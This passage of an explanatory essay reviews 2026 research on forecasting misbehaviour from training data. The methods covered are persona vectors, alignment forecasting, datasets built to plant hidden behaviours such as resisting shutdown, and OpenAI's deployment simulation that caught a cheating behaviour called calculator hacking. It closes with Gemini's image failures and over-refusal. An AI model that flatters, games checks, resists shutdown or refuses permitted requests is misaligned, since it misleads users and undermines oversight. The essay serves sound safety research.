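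*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate back almost to normal. Changing the features changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that they help to cause it. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

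*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the effect is ordinary generalisation and rejects explanations based on personas. It claims that the effect depends on the particular data and that researchers can predict it from how the original model represents that data. However, when the researchers paraphrased the test prompts or added random words to them, misalignment rose or fell in ways they could not predict from their measures. A method that works only for one wording would be of limited use to a developer, since users word their requests in many different ways.

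### Measuring a named trait in the training data

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea of a character inside the model into a way of checking data before training. The developer first names a trait, such as sycophancy, and describes it. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait, instructions that discourage it, and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Its internal activity while it writes is a long list of numbers, and the persona vector is the difference between two averages:

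v = average activity in answers with the trait − average activity in answers without it

The developer can then score a dataset without training on it. For each prompt in the data, the method takes the answer the dataset supplies and the answer the model would have given anyway, and measures how far each one's activity points in the direction of v:

expected shift = average of (score of the dataset's answer − score of the model's own answer)

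Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training changes a model only where the data differs from what the model already does. A flattering dataset would barely change a model that was already just as flattering. In the paper's tests, models trained on datasets with a larger expected shift tended to show more of the trait. A developer could have used this method on data like that behind the GPT-4o update, but only if it had first thought to check for sycophancy.

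Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried a cruder method that needs no contrasting answers. They averaged the model's internal activity over the training examples, added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered test questions, and counted how often the answers showed a bias. The training data appeared unrelated to the bias, and neither a keyword search nor a language model found anything suspicious in it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place:

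| Favourite | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The third correctly predicts a preference for Reagan but a mild one, whereas the trained model named him almost every time. The fourth is wrong, since training on data meant to favour New York almost eliminated the preference. Wang and colleagues also report the best result from a range of multiples, which makes the method look better than it is, because a developer cannot know which multiple is best before training the model. The method's main advantage is speed, as it took 449 seconds of computing time for the panda data instead of 2,519, but it works only for a bias that somebody has thought to ask about.

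### Forecasting misbehaviour from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test so far. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets of about 1,000 examples each and measured 16 types of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They measured each type with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. A forecaster then had to estimate the probability that training would increase a given misbehaviour in a given model by clearly more than the changes that harmless data caused. They tested the forecaster on unseen datasets and the five most capable models, because a developer would usually want to predict a stronger model's behaviour from that of weaker ones.

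Their method combines four numbers:

- α, how often this misbehaviour had appeared after other training runs;
- γ, how strongly and consistently the data pushes towards it, in the judgement of a language model that inspects the dataset;
- B, the highest such score for any of the misbehaviours;
- b, how often the model already misbehaves in this way.

The probability is then

P(misbehaviour increases) = σ(β₀ + β₁α + β₂γ + β₃B + β₄b)

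σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for propensities. The researchers fitted the β weights to earlier training runs. They scored the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The combined method | 0.801 |
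| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 |
| An open model trained on the task | 0.682 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the models that only read a sample of the data | 0.653 |
| The model under study, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

A score of 0.801 is good enough for deciding which datasets to inspect first, but not for approving or rejecting them automatically. On a test with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 69.7 per cent of the time. If it was equally accurate for both, about six in ten of its warnings would be false alarms in the original test set, where only about 22 per cent of cases showed an increase.

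When Chen and colleagues removed the examples the method had flagged in a widely used dataset, four models became less misaligned on the multiple-choice questions but showed no clear improvement in a test with longer, open-ended conversations.

All 16 types of misbehaviour were listed before the test began. But the fitted formula relied almost entirely on B, which describes how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind, and B closely tracked how many types increased. A high B might therefore also indicate increases in types that nobody had listed. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving some types out when fitting the formula, but have not yet done so.

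### When people cannot see the effect

Ye and colleagues deliberately built datasets whose effects are hard to predict. One of their several automated searches repeatedly edits a description of a dataset, generates the data, trains a small model on it, and keeps the descriptions that produce a chosen behaviour without looking suspicious. The searches produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism by apologising repeatedly.

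The researchers then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and guess which of the eight behaviours each would produce. The 21 who passed an attention check made 168 guesses and were right 63 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86 per cent of the time, but some of its correct guesses were "resisting shutdown", which was true of 67 per cent of the datasets. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the people were right 21 per cent of the time and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing.

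A difference in the tasks could explain why the same model did no better than chance in Chen and colleagues' test when it only read a sample of the data. Ye and colleagues' readers knew that each dataset produced at least one behaviour on a short list. Chen and colleagues' forecasters had to decide whether anything would happen at all, and most of the time nothing did. A developer about to train a model has to make the same judgement as Chen and colleagues' forecasters.

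Ye and colleagues searched for data that would fool a reader and found that it exists in large amounts, but their results do not show how predictable ordinary training data is. 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried as on the small model they used. This fell to 53 per cent for the datasets that every automated reader had got wrong. The effects were often small, and some did not recur when the researchers repeated the training.

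### Finding effects that nobody has named

Developers can use most of these methods to study a trait they already know about, but they also need a way to notice traits they haven't thought to look for.

Ye and colleagues also tried their test without answer options, asking a language model to read each dataset and propose four possible side effects. For 19 per cent of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. The model therefore came at least somewhat close for the rest, even though the datasets were built to deceive it.

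*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more mechanical method for preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts in each answer, then test which concepts are significantly more common in the preferred answers. The result is a list of things the model might learn, which nobody had to name in advance.

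Their reasoning starts from a standard result about this type of training. If the reward is a sum of scores for separate, independent concepts, the trained model's preference for an answer is

log P(new) = log P(old) + (1 ÷ β) × (score for concept 1 + score for concept 2 + …) + constant

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Every concept that earns reward becomes more common, whether or not the developer cared about it. If users prefer answers that are clear and flattering, the model learns to be both. This fits OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, in which a signal meant to capture helpfulness also favoured agreement.

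When Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to Dolci, a common open dataset, it flagged flattery and weaker safeguards as possible side effects. After training on Dolci, a model was indeed easier to trick into giving unsafe answers. The method is probably the most promising way to find side effects that nobody has named in advance, though someone still has to read the list of predicted effects and recognise which are harmful.

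### Tests that catch problems before release

Testing the finished model before release can catch side effects that the developer did not predict from the data. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes de-identified conversations that users had with the previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds.

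The study used about 1.3 million ordinary conversations across four releases of GPT-5 models. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would become more or less common 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before, covered some of the same types. On those types, the method was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for predictions based on the difficult prompts.

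For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. They also underestimated the rate of one form of cheating, which the researchers call calculator hacking, by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Better engineering might reduce these differences.

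Calculator hacking is also the method's best success. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and nobody had listed it in advance. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed it before the model's release. They tested the audit on past data, so they knew there was something to find, but the audit did not need a description of it.

### What could have flagged Gemini's failure

If a hidden instruction caused Gemini's failure, methods that inspect training data could not have predicted it. If Solana is right that Google trained a smaller model to rewrite prompts, there was a dataset to inspect, but most of these methods could have shown only that the data trained the model to add ethnicities to descriptions of people. Google already knew that, because it was the purpose of the data. It needed to know that the model would do this for medieval kings as well as for mechanics.

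The forecast would therefore have to cover each kind of request separately. A persona vector for variety would give only one figure for the whole dataset. A useful warning would have been that tuning was likely to improve pictures of doctors but make pictures of soldiers inaccurate.

Replaying real requests through the complete app would have been more reliable, because such a test can detect a fault whether it comes from an instruction, a rewriter or the image model. It also would not have needed many requests. In the earlier made-up example, one request in 100 is about history and half of those go wrong, so the fault would affect 0.5 per cent of requests. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new misbehaviours at about 0.003 per cent, roughly 170 times lower.

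Bard had no earlier image requests to replay, since the feature was new. Google could have used requests to its other image tools, or public collections of prompts. Williams and colleagues found that public conversations gave weaker but still informative forecasts for text, though they did not test image requests.

Anyone checking the pictures would also have needed to look for problems that weren't on Google's published list of dangers. A grader that knew enough history would have had a good chance of catching the popes and the senators if asked whether each picture matched its request. Today's language models could supply much of that knowledge, but Google's own reviewers could have supplied it in early 2024.

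The refusals would have been easier to catch, because researchers had named over-refusal and published a test for it, XSTest, before Gemini's image feature launched. Google could have sent the app requests that differed in one word, such as "a white couple" and "a Chinese couple", and compared how often it refused each. Since Raghavan wrote that the model became more cautious over time, Google would have had to repeat this comparison after every change, including any after launch.

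Finally, the warning would have had to reach someone who could delay the release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o even though its testers sensed a problem, and has since promised to block launches over such concerns even when the measurements look good. If Solana's sources are right that the Gemini team heard about "overdiversification" before launch, Google may have needed a similar rule more than a better forecast.
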